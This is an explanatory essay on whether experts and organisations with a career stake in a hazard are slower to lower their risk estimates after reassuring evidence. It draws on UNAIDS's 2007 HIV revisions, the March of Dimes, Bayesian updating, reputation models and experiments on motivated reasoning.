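# How Career Stakes in a Hazard Affect Experts' Response to Evidence of Lower Risk

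## What it means for an expert to have a stake in a risk

An expert or organisation has a career stake in a hazard when their income, standing, sense of purpose or survival depends on other people taking it seriously. The hazard may be a virus, a software fault, an asteroid or an AI system. People who study these hazards professionally usually know more about them than anyone else, and governments and the public rely on their estimates. They also stand to lose something if the danger turns out to be small. Reassuring evidence is evidence that is more likely to turn up if the risk is low than if it is high. Does a career stake make experts slower to lower their estimates when such evidence arrives?

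The Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), an agency that exists to fight one disease, faced evidence of lower risk in 2007. In 2006 it had estimated that 39.5 million people were living with HIV. In November 2007, UNAIDS and the World Health Organization (WHO) put the number at 33.2 million. They also revised the 2006 estimate to 32.7 million, about 17% below the published figure, according to amfAR's *UNAIDS Revises Global HIV/AIDS Estimates* (2007). The estimate for India alone fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million.

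Better sampling explained most of the change. Earlier figures often came from pregnant women at prenatal clinics, who were more likely than other women to live in cities and be sexually active. The new figures came from household interviews and blood tests in 30 badly affected countries, as KFF Health News reported in *UNAIDS/WHO Lower Global HIV/AIDS Estimates*. James Chin, a former WHO AIDS expert at the University of California, Berkeley, accused the agencies of exaggerating to attract funding. Paul De Lay, who directed evidence and monitoring at UNAIDS, called the idea "absurd" and said that rigging the numbers was technically impossible. Chin's own estimate was 25 million people with HIV, according to PBS News Hour's *U.N. Report Reduces AIDS Estimates by Millions* (2007).

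The figures do not settle that argument. An agency protecting its budget might have kept using the clinic data for too long, but so might an agency with no budget to protect, if it had nothing better to use. Officials also said that the lower estimates did not change the need for more money, as aidsmap noted in *UNAIDS reduces estimate of global HIV prevalence to 33 million*. They may have said this to protect their funding, but it could equally be a fair remark, given that 33 million people still had HIV.

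### Kinds of stake

Money is the easiest stake to see. The most widely used medical definition of a conflict of interest, which Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) discuss in *Understanding “interests”*, covers conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to distort judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also names non-financial interests in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*: rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs. For an expert on a hazard, the most obvious non-financial stake is a reputation built on past warnings. The expert's identity can also be at stake, since someone who has spent twenty years trying to prevent a catastrophe may find it painful to learn that it was never likely.

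An organisation with a budget and mission to defend can protect itself by moving to a new hazard as well as by exaggerating the old one. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began as a foundation against polio, and after the Salk vaccine succeeded in 1955 it had to close or find a new purpose. It did not go on insisting that polio was as dangerous as ever. *Marching to a Different Mission*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then recovered after settling on birth defects. By the March of Dimes' own account, its leader, Basil O'Connor, announced the new mission in July 1958 after five years of preparation, so planning had started before the vaccine's large field trial of 1954.

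Researchers disagree about whether non-financial stakes should be called conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that most should not. On their account, a true conflict could in theory be eliminated, pushes judgement in a consistent direction, and can spread well beyond one individual, as corporate sponsorship does. A desire for fame does not push in a consistent direction, because a scientist can become famous on either side of a controversy. Wiersma and colleagues reply that status and reputation may motivate people more strongly than money does, and that these motives are often intertwined with financial ones.

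A career stake in a hazard partly meets Bero and Grundy's criteria. Its direction is fairly predictable, since someone known for warning about a virus generally gains when others think the virus is dangerous. But it is hard to eliminate, because an expert can't get rid of a record of past warnings the way an investor can sell shares.

There can also be a stake in a risk being low, as tobacco companies have had for decades. Both kinds of stake were at issue in a Scottish court in 2005, in a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid witnesses were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to tobacco research. Bero and Grundy think this gets the priorities wrong, because the evidence that industry money distorts research is much stronger than the evidence about personal commitment.

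One measurement of this opposite stake comes from opinion articles about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* found that 84% of articles with industry funding or authors with industry ties took a positive view of the drug, compared with 39% of the others. This does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may seek out doctors who already like the product, which would be a selection effect.

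### How far a belief should move

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the change. The rule uses a prior, which is the probability a person held before seeing the evidence, and a likelihood ratio. For reassuring evidence, the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the risk were not real than if it were. The new odds that the risk is real are the prior odds divided by this ratio.

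Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a new virus can cause a severe pandemic. A survey then finds few severe cases, a result that is four times as likely if the virus cannot do this as if it can. The expert's odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. A colleague also starts at 20% but suspects that the survey missed many severe cases, so the colleague treats the result as only 1.5 times as likely if the virus cannot cause a severe pandemic. The colleague's odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%.

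An expert under-updates when they move their estimate in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. Whether the colleague has done this depends on the survey. If it missed severe cases, 14% may be right and the first expert has over-reacted. If the survey was sound, the colleague has under-updated, perhaps because they want the virus to stay important or perhaps because they made an honest mistake about sampling. The 14% figure alone can't distinguish these cases. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) states formally that even when a belief is recorded before and after, nobody can judge the change without knowing the true strength of the evidence.

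### Revisions that an observer could predict

A sequence of estimates can be more revealing than a single one. A rational forecaster should expect their future estimates to equal their current one on average, because the current estimate should already include any change they expect. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Suppose the survey in the virus example is reassuring 80% of the time if the threat is unreal and 20% of the time if it is real, which gives the ratio of four. The first expert, who starts with a 20% probability that the threat is real, should expect a reassuring result with probability 68% and an alarming one with probability 32%. A reassuring result would lower the estimate to about 6%, and an alarming one would raise it to 50%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is exactly 20%.

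So a rational forecaster can know in advance which direction a revision is more likely to take, which here is down, but cannot expect the estimate to change on average. A run of reductions is therefore not proof of anything by itself. An engineer who suspects that a dam is faulty should become slightly less suspicious after each flood season the dam survives, and the small chance of a very large increase in suspicion balances those small reductions.

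Under-updating does leave a detectable pattern in later estimates, though. If the survey was sound, the colleague's estimate is 14% when the evidence supports 6%, and an observer who knows this can predict that the estimate will tend to fall. If the colleague discounts a second survey of the same quality in the same way, the estimate will either fall to 10% or rise to 20%. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, is about 12%. Four reassuring surveys in a row would lower the estimate from 20% to 14%, 10%, 7% and then 5%, in a series of modest cuts instead of one large one.

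Researchers have turned the idea into statistical tests. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of AI agents, tested whether each change in belief was related to the belief held just before it. Rational updating should produce no relationship, while a positive slope, meaning that high beliefs tend to rise further, indicates entrenchment. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved a related result: the movement in a rational person's beliefs must equal, on average, the reduction in that person's uncertainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in belief, and uncertainty by multiplying the probability of an event by the probability of its absence. For the first expert, uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The survey should reduce it by about 0.042 on average, which matches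 the average squared change in belief. If beliefs move less than uncertainty falls, that suggests under-reaction.

These tests work on averages and therefore need many forecasts. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, could apply the second test to betting on more than 20,000 sporting events. An agency devoted to one epidemic provides only one series of estimates. In 2007, UNAIDS and WHO put new HIV infections at 2.5 million a year, after estimating about 5 million not long before, and officials could not rule out further downward revisions, according to Minnesota Daily's *Global AIDS statistics drop, but the improvement might only be on paper*. Once household surveys had shown that clinic samples produced overestimates in several countries, an observer might have guessed that the next correction would also be downward.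 Such predictable corrections look like under-updating, but they would also occur if an agency with no wish to keep the total high revised each country's figure only when that country's own survey arrived.

### Why a quiet outcome proves little

Often the reassuring evidence is that nothing terrible happened, which can have three explanations. In a false alarm, the harm would not have occurred even without precautions. In an averted hazard, the danger was real and precautions prevented most of the harm. In a lucky escape, the danger was real and chance, rather than precautions, prevented the harm. Programmers hurried to repair the Y2K bug, a computer date fault, before the year 2000, and people still disagree about how much of a false alarm it was.

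Bayes' rule shows that the outcome alone doesn't determine how much an estimate of risk should change. Suppose again that the prior probability that a hazard is real is 20%, and that a real hazard would cause serious harm 75% of the time if no one took precautions. If no serious harm occurs, the estimate should drop to about 6%, because that outcome is four times as likely if the hazard isn't real. Now suppose people took precautions that would prevent 90% of those harms. Even a real hazard would then cause no serious harm 92.5% of the time, so the same outcome should lower the estimate only to about 19%.

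An expert who trusts the precautions can reasonably stay worried after a quiet year, because the precautions may be why it was quiet. But people with a stake in a hazard have often designed the precautions too, which gives them a second reason to think highly of those precautions. Better evidence has to come from something other than the quiet year itself, such as what happened in places that took no precautions.

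The HIV figures contain both kinds of good news. UN officials credited prevention programmes, and Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, spoke of "a return on investment" (UN News, *Revised UN estimates show over 33 million people worldwide living with HIV*). Prevention cannot explain why the estimated number of people living with HIV in 2006 fell from 39.5 million to 32.7 million, since both numbers describe the same year. It may well explain part of the fall in new infections in sub-Saharan Africa, from 2.2 million in 2001 to 1.7 million in 2007, according to KFF Health News.

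### What a good test needs

A convincing test of whether career stakes make experts slower to accept evidence of lower risk would start with a record of how large they thought the risk was before the evidence arrived. Without that record, experts can remember being less worried than they were, and critics can remember them as more worried. UNAIDS is a good case for such a test because it publishes its estimates.

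The test would also need evidence of known strength. Experimenters can provide this by giving people artificial signals that are correct with a stated probability, but that makes the task less realistic. Little and Nunnari used natural information instead. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposition, and told some of them their side before they read about it and others only afterwards. The order in which people learn these facts should not affect a rational person's final belief. Yet being told to argue in favour raised support by about 7% among those who learned their side late, and by nearly 12% among those who learned it early. Everyone had seen comparable information, so honest doubts about its quality cannot easily explain the difference.

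Researchers have to measure the stake, preferably by degree, such as how much of a person's income depends on the hazard or how many public warnings that person has issued. They can then check whether experts with larger stakes revise their estimates less. Chin asserted that people at UNAIDS had a motive but did not measure it, and he had a public position of his own to defend.

Finally, the test needs a comparison group without the stake, because people with nothing to gain also update badly. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Participants over-reacted to weak signals, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and under-reacted to strong ones. The formula fitted to their answers implies that people treat evidence with a likelihood ratio of four as if the ratio were about three. If that carried over to the virus example, someone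 with no stake would lower their estimate only to between 7% and 8%, instead of the correct 6%. Only an estimate above that range could be evidence that the stake influenced an expert. Even then, the comparison might mislead, because people who already find a hazard alarming are more likely to make a career of it. An experimenter can remove this selection effect by assigning stakes at random, but virologists' careers are not randomly assigned.

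## Why a stake might slow a downward revision, and why it might not

A career stake could affect what an expert believes, what the expert will say in public, or who becomes an expert in the first place. Any of these effects can keep a published estimate high after evidence of lower risk. An observer could try to tell them apart by checking, for example, whether the expert's private estimate has fallen and whether the expert is just as slow to accept evidence of higher risk.

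### Protecting a reputation for competence

Experts may resist revising an estimate because doing so shows that the earlier one was wrong. Prendergast and Stole (1996) modeled this mathematically in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*. In their model, a manager adjusts the investment in a project as information about its profitability arrives. More capable managers get more accurate information. Managers know their own ability, but the market has to infer it from how much their investments change.

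Every manager at first has a reason to move too far from what everyone previously expected, because people with accurate information should move further than people with poor information, so a large change makes a manager look well informed. Later on, a large change suggests that the manager's early information was poor, since accurate information would have left little to correct. Managers then become too conservative and stick to their investments even when new information gives them good reason to change.

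If experts on a virus behaved like this, newcomers would overreact to the first data and veterans would underreact to data collected a year later. But the model applies equally to good and bad news, so veterans should be as reluctant to make a large increase in their estimates as a large cut. The model could not explain why veterans would raise their estimates freely and resist only reductions.

Fund managers in the technology bubble show part of the pattern. *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (Greenwood and Nagel, 2008) found that younger managers chased trends, while older ones did not. Around the peak, the younger managers held more technology stocks relative to their funds' benchmarks. But Greenwood and Nagel attribute this to inexperience, which would produce the same contrast even if no manager cared about reputation.

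Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, models an expert who may stick to a first report that they now doubt. A company owner hires a consultant to say whether a project is good or bad. Both are equally likely beforehand. The consultant receives a signal and reports it, then receives a better signal and reports again. The owner decides whether to invest, and afterwards everyone learns the truth. The consultant's future pay depends on how able the owner then thinks they are. The first signal is right more often than chance if the consultant is smart, but no better than a coin toss if they are mediocre. The second is informative for both.

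If all consultants were honest, the best record for a consultant's reputation would be being right twice, followed by correcting a mistake, then abandoning a right answer, and finally being wrong twice. A mediocre consultant whose two signals conflict can therefore gamble by repeating the first report, which leads to either the best record or the worst. Changing the report leads to one of the two in between.

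In one of Li's examples, only one consultant in a thousand is smart. A smart consultant's first signal is right 95% of the time and the second always is. A mediocre consultant's first signal is a coin toss and the second is right 90% of the time. Suppose everyone starts out reporting honestly. Smart consultants are right twice in 95% of cases and correct a mistake in the other 5%, while mediocre consultants do each equally often. A consultant who is right twice is therefore about 19 times as likely to be smart as one who corrects a mistake. For a mediocre consultant whose signals conflict, repeating the first report offers a 10% chance of a reward worth 19, while changing it offers a 90% chance of a reward worth 1. Repeating it is the better gamble, so some mediocre consultants start to bluff by doing so. As more of them bluff, being right twice becomes weaker evidence that a consultant is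 smart, and correcting a mistake becomes stronger evidence. The two options become equally attractive when mediocre consultants bluff in half of the cases where their signals conflict, each time ignoring a signal that is 90% reliable in favour of a coin toss.

Smart consultants in this example always report honestly because they trust their second signal. They no longer always do so if mediocre consultants' signals improve faster than theirs. If smart consultants' first signals are also accurate enough, everyone repeats the first report, so the second is worthless to the owner.

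When a wrong decision would be disastrous, an employer will pay far more for a smart expert than for a mediocre one, which makes it more tempting for mediocre experts to gamble on sticking to a doubted report. In an example from an earlier version of the model, *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li, 2003), they do so 32% of the time if pay is proportional to perceived ability and 49% of the time if pay rises with the fifth power of perceived ability. In the second case, so many mediocre experts stick to their reports that a change of mind becomes the better sign of talent, at least until the truth comes out. Li suggests that employers may value changes of mind more in work such as preparing for major natural disasters.

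Being wrong twice harms an expert only if people find out. Li's model assumes that they will, but people may never learn whether a 20% estimate of a severe pandemic was too high. Employers would then have to judge experts by consistency alone, which gives even a smart expert a reason to repeat the first report. This extends Li's reasoning and is not one of Li's results. If it is right, experts should revise more freely when an answer is due soon. A 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann, which Li cites, found that forecasters of US Treasury bill rates, who soon learn whether they were right, changed their forecasts too much rather than too little.

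An expert might also respond to reassuring evidence by saying nothing. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who chooses when to predict an event. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a later one hurts it more, while silence slowly improves it. The model covers making predictions, not withdrawing them, but if something similar holds for revisions, an old estimate could remain on the record long after the expert stopped believing it.

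Courts can add a legal penalty for changing one's mind. Expert Institute's *Your Expert Witness May Change Their Mind* quotes Neil Gorsuch, now a US Supreme Court justice, on a claim against expert witnesses. Gorsuch warned that letting the claim proceed would give experts reason to be "very wary" of changing their minds, even when professional standards required it.

### When false reassurance costs more than false alarm

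An expert can lower their private estimate of a risk by the right amount and still have a reason to warn the public as strongly as before. This happens when there is blame asymmetry, meaning that people blame experts more for wrongly reassuring them than for wrongly alarming them.

Let *p* be the expert's probability that the hazard is real. If the expert keeps the alarm up and the hazard is not real, the expert pays a penalty *A* for needless alarm. If the expert stands down and the hazard is real, the penalty is *B* for false reassurance. The expected penalty for keeping the alarm up is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and for standing down it is *p* × *B*. Keeping the alarm up is therefore the safer choice for the expert when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to:

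*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose false reassurance is 19 times as bad for the expert as needless alarm, so that *A* = 1 and *B* = 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. In the virus example, the first expert's estimate falls a long way, from 20% to about 6%, but stays above the threshold, so the expert keeps warning. A second survey of the same quality would lower the estimate to about 1.5%, and the expert would stop warning. The colleague who discounts such surveys would stop only after the fourth.

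The same asymmetry affects published numbers. Suppose an expert forecasts the number of deaths and gets 19 times as much blame for each death the forecast is too low by as for each death it is too high by. The forecast that minimises expected blame is the 95th percentile of the expert's range, which the true number has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Evidence that lowers the middle of the range without ruling out the worst cases would hardly change that forecast.

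A low threshold may be right for the public as well as for the expert. If an unannounced epidemic would do the public 19 times as much harm as a needless alarm, the public should also want the alarm kept in place at 6%. The expert's incentives cause trouble when they differ from the public's. If the public's ratio were nine to one, its threshold would be 10%, and an expert who kept the alarm in place at 6% would leave the public worse off. One reason to expect such a gap is that *A* may be small, since an expert can often credit a quiet outcome to the precautions.

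Blame asymmetry does not require a career stake in the hazard. A health minister who knows nothing about viruses can face the same penalties, and the economist John Quiggin has made a similar argument about incentives and the Y2K bug. A career stake may widen the asymmetry, since someone whose job is to warn about a danger would look especially foolish for missing it. A researcher could test whether blame asymmetry explains slow revision by comparing an expert's public position with an anonymous estimate made on the same day. If the anonymous estimate has also barely changed after strong evidence of lower risk, blame asymmetry cannot be the full explanation.

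### Wanting the warning to be right

Motivated reasoning would affect the private estimate as well. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, called a directional goal. On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal search their memories for facts and rules that would justify the conclusion to an impartial observer, and accept it only if they find enough. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, so they feel objective.

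An expert with warnings to defend might read the reassuring virus survey and accurately remember three earlier surveys that missed severe cases, but fail to recall, or never look for, the surveys that got the answer right. The expert might then conclude that the new result is only weak evidence, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still arrive at 14% instead of 6%.

In experiments that Kunda reviews, people told that caffeine was bad for them remembered consuming less of it than people told that it was good for them. People told that introverts do better academically were quicker to remember times they had behaved like introverts. But extraverts in such studies, though they shifted their descriptions of themselves, still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. Kunda concludes that people believe what they want only as far as they can find reasons for it, and that they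 often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong.

Motivated reasoning should therefore matter most when reassuring evidence is ambiguous. In their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report that it seems more common with ambiguous information and that rewarding accuracy can reduce it. They expect it to be stronger when a belief is central to someone's identity. They also cite research suggesting a tipping point at which overwhelming contrary evidence changes people's minds. An expert might then defend a high estimate through several mildly reassuring studies and cut it sharply after a decisive one. Blame asymmetry predicts a similarly sudden standing down, so an observer would need a record of the expert's private estimates to tell the two apart.

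Hutmacher and colleagues note that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so a judgement that looks biased may come from the prior belief alone. An expert with strong earlier evidence that a virus is dangerous has good reason to doubt a survey that finds almost no severe cases. One study they discuss measured separately what participants believed about a policy and what they wanted to be true, then asked them to judge the methods of a fictitious study. Both the beliefs and the wishes contributed to bias.

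It is also unclear whether hazard experts want the risk to be lower. A virologist may want past warnings to look wise, but probably also wants to live in a world without a pandemic. Motivated reasoning could then make reassuring evidence more welcome. Knowing that someone earns a living from a hazard does not establish which wish is stronger.

### Who enters the field and who leaves

Experts on a hazard may give higher estimates of its risk than outsiders do, even if their careers have not affected their judgement, because the field attracts people who are already alarmed.

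Suppose the available evidence supports a 10% risk, and a group of students makes honest but imprecise estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only those with estimates above 15% enter the field, its members will start with an average estimate of about 17.5%. That average is too high because only people who overestimated the risk entered, even though no one lied or reasoned from self-interest. An outsider who knew this should adjust the field's estimate downwards.

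Selection can also favour good judgement. Some people may recognise the early signs of a danger sooner than others. If the danger is real, they will be among the first to work on it, and their higher estimates will be more accurate than everyone else's. An outsider who adjusted those estimates downwards would discard information. Both accounts predict that early entrants will give high estimates. If noise brought them in, their estimates should tend to fall as better evidence accumulates, whereas if good judgement did, later evidence should tend to support their estimates, and they may do well on other forecasts that researchers can score sooner.

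Neither account implies that experts under-update. Someone inside the field who starts at 40% and sees the reassuring virus survey should fall to about 14%, and an outsider who starts at 5% should fall to about 1%. The insider is still far more worried afterwards, although both have responded correctly. A fair test therefore has to compare the factor by which each person's odds fell, rather than their final estimates.

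Departures can also hide how much experts have lowered their estimates. Suppose ten experts all put the risk at 20%. Reassuring evidence persuades five of them, who lower their estimates to 6% and go to work on something else. The other five find the evidence weaker, lower their estimates to 14% and stay. The average among the original ten has halved to 10%, but a new survey of the field would find 14%. Researchers can avoid this error only by following the same people over time, including those who leave.

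### Organisations that need a reason to continue

An organisation has employees, donors and buildings that depend on its mission, so its leaders may have more to lose from evidence of lower risk than any single expert does. If they respond mainly to keep the organisation alive, they are likely to question the evidence or delay publicising it. Resistance is likely to be strongest in organisations that cannot move to other work.

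The March of Dimes, then called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, did nearly the opposite. In 1951, when Jonas Salk began developing a polio vaccine with the foundation's money, its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and said that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that O'Connor asked Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. Glasser then put that planning aside for 18 months to help direct the 1954 field trial of the vaccine. The foundation had paid for and helped to run research that could remove its reason to exist. According to Time's *Medicine*, when the foundation was about to announce its new programme, it gave as the reason that victory over paralytic polio had been substantially achieved.

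The leaders did want the organisation to survive. They commissioned a Gallup survey of 2,000 people, and Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 leaders of local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that supporters would accept a new cause. Glasser drew up 28 criteria for choosing one, including that the problem should threaten people in every region and social class, which suited an organisation that relied on small donations. He considered old age and mental illness, among other problems, and the foundation eventually chose arthritis and birth defects. David Sills, a Columbia researcher, studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, his book raised the question of what happens to their energy once the job is done.

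Moving on was expensive. Donations fell for ten years and did not return to their 1954 peak of more than $64 million until the 1980s. By 1959, the foundation's chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. Local chapters of an existing arthritis charity refused to merge with the foundation, which later gave up its arthritis programme. Leaders of another charity who knew this history could reasonably conclude that they had a lot to lose by declaring victory.

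Honesty was also easy in this case, because polio had been a real danger and the foundation could take credit for defeating it. O'Connor would have found it much harder to announce that polio had never been very dangerous and that donors had wasted their money. The March of Dimes shows that an organisation with a large stake can accept evidence that a hazard has shrunk, but it provides little evidence of how one would respond to signs of a false alarm.

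### Pressures to revise sooner

Experts who keep an alarm up for too long may lose credibility, making people less likely to heed their next warning. In the blame formula, this raises *A*. If a history of false alarms tripled the penalty for another one, from 1 to 3, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 14%, and the expert with a 6% estimate would drop the alarm. The size of this effect depends on whether audiences lose trust after false alarms, which a later section examines. It also depends on how long experts expect to stay in the job, since someone about to retire has less reason to protect the value of future warnings.

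Researchers can also gain by showing that a famous danger is smaller than people think. James Chin's low estimate of HIV infections got him into the newspapers. Prendergast and Stole's model suggests that newcomers have the most to gain, because they have no earlier estimates to defend and can show confidence in their information by moving far from the accepted figure. This would speed up downward revisions, but it could also produce cuts larger than the evidence justifies. The pressure to agree with colleagues works against this incentive. Li notes that in models of herding, where smart experts tend to receive the same information, a lone dissenter looks less able.

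An expert's stake also depends on how easily they could find other work, because they stand to lose only the difference between their present job and the next best one. An epidemiologist who can apply the same methods to another virus loses little when one virus turns out to be mild, while someone whose skills and reputation concern a single hazard may lose almost everything. The March of Dimes had a virus research programme and a national network of volunteers that it could use elsewhere, but the change still took years. If career stakes slow updating, among experts who began with the same estimate and saw the same evidence, those with the fewest alternatives should revise least.

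### How the predictions differ

| Explanation | What should happen after reassuring evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for competence | Veterans make smaller public revisions than newcomers, especially if the truth will not come out soon | Veterans are just as slow to revise in anonymous forecasts |
| Blame asymmetry | Private estimates fall by the right amount, while the public alarm stays up and then drops suddenly | Private estimates also stay too high, or changing the penalties makes no difference |
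| Motivated reasoning | Private and public estimates both fall too little, most of all when the evidence is ambiguous | Experts judge reassuring and alarming studies of equal quality by the same standard, allowing for prior beliefs |
| Selection effects | Insiders start higher but their odds move as far as outsiders' do, and those whom the evidence persuades may leave | Insiders' odds move less than outsiders' in response to the same evidence |
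| Organisational survival | Leaders question or delay good news, especially if the organisation has no other use | Leaders publicise the good news promptly, even at a cost to the organisation |
| Fear of crying wolf | Experts with past false alarms stand down sooner | A history of false alarms makes no difference |
| Rewards for overturning a consensus | Newcomers make the largest cuts, which are sometimes too large | Newcomers cut no further than veterans |
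| Ease of moving to other work | Experts with transferable skills revise more readily | Experts with few alternatives revise just as readily |

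## Experiments on stakes and judgement

Experimenters cannot assign careers at random, but they can give people a temporary stake and see whether it changes how they judge the same material. The stakes are usually small and often last only an hour or two. Most participants are students, but one experiment used professionals whose job is to assess risk.

### Forensic experts hired by one side

American courts sometimes must decide whether a sex offender is likely to offend again, and either side can hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess the risk. The expert has a small stake in the risk being high if working for the prosecution, or low if working for the defence.

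Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) created these stakes artificially in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in exchange for paid consulting work. 108 experts went on to score the same offenders from the same case files. The researchers had led some to believe that the prosecution was paying them and others that the defence was.

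Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The two groups' averages differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap that large would mean the average prosecution expert rated an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did.

Each expert scored four offenders on two instruments, and the bias was much larger on the more subjective one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, because experts can more easily find reasons for a preferred score when an instrument leaves more to their judgement. In UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, Murrie called the findings "disappointing" and compared them to evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint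 analysis.

The experiment did not include experts working for neither side, so the gap of 0.85 could come from prosecution experts scoring too high, defence experts scoring too low, or both. It was also the largest gap, and Murrie and colleagues concluded only that "some" experts showed the effect. The experts learned who had hired them before they gave any score, and none of them revised an estimate. The experiment therefore shows that a stake can affect a first assessment, but not that it makes people slow to change one.

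### Reading a lawsuit from one side

A stake might change how people interpret evidence, or only what they conclude once they have read it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that separate these possibilities. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a real lawsuit, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same file, privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. On average, plaintiffs predicted an award about $14,500 higher than defendants did.

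In a later version, some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 when they learned their roles first and about $6,900 when they learned them afterwards. Pairs who learned their roles first failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. When they made their predictions, all of them had the same file and the same interest in winning. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment found a similar effect of learning one's side early.

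Most hazard experts are like the pairs who learned their roles first, since they usually have their careers before reassuring evidence arrives. But participants in the lawsuit experiments had an opponent in the dispute they were judging, which may encourage people to look for arguments more than reading a survey of virus cases would.

The bias also lost money for the people who held it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had participants negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer their strikes lasted. If people had only been pretending to believe their own side's case, their growing losses would have given them good reason to stop. Babcock and Loewenstein report a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and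 school boards in Pennsylvania, although those roles were not randomly assigned.

The same review describes a way to reduce the bias. Participants who had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating failed to settle 4% of the time, compared with 35% for those who made no list, so the bias was not simply a fixed wish to win.

### Standing by a first estimate

In models of reputation such as Li's, employers see consistency as a sign of ability. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, tested this with a principal–agent experiment, in which one participant (the principal) relies on the work of another (the agent). They found that consistency was associated with skill and that other people valued it, which gave participants a reason to be consistent. In an earlier working paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), they argued that people use consistency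 to signal "personal and intellectual strength".

This supports one step in the argument about reputation, which is that people act consistently to appear competent. Like the models, it does not show that they resist reassuring evidence in particular.

### Good and bad news about oneself

To show that a stake makes experts slow to accept reassuring evidence, an experiment has to compare their responses to reassuring and alarming evidence of equal strength. Economists often do this by estimating a number, β, for each kind of evidence. A person treats evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L* as if its ratio were *L* to the power β. A β of 1 means the person follows Bayes' rule, and a β below 1 means they under-update.

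In the virus example, the reassuring survey had a ratio of 4, but the colleague treated it as 1.5, which gives a β of about 0.29. Suppose an equally strong alarming survey then arrives. The two surveys cancel out, so the estimate should return to 20%. It does if the colleague's β is 0.29 for both kinds of news. But if the colleague discounts only reassuring news, the estimate falls from 20% to 14% and then rises to 40%, twice what it should be.

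Experimenters have mostly looked for this asymmetry in people's beliefs about themselves. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave participants objective information about their intelligence and looks. Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they paid too little attention to the strength of the evidence, revised their beliefs much less predictably, and became averse to more information. In a control task unrelated to themselves, it made no difference whether the news was good or bad.

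In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues repeatedly asked 656 undergraduates how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others. Between these questions, the students received feedback that was informative but sometimes wrong. They gave more weight to positive feedback than to negative feedback, and revised their estimates too little overall. Both biases were much smaller when the feedback had nothing to do with their own ability, according to the paper's 2022 version.

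Money alone seems to have less effect. At laboratories in London and Berlin, 222 participants tried to work out which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held the reverse. For some participants, one urn was worth £10 and the other 10 pence, while for the rest both were worth 10 pence. They knew the prior probability and gave a new estimate after each of five draws. Participants did not respond more strongly to good news, a ball that favoured the £10 urn, than to a ball that favoured the other urn. Their average β was close to 1 for both, and no sizeable group of participants was biased. In another experiment, raising the stake to as much as $80 made no clear difference.

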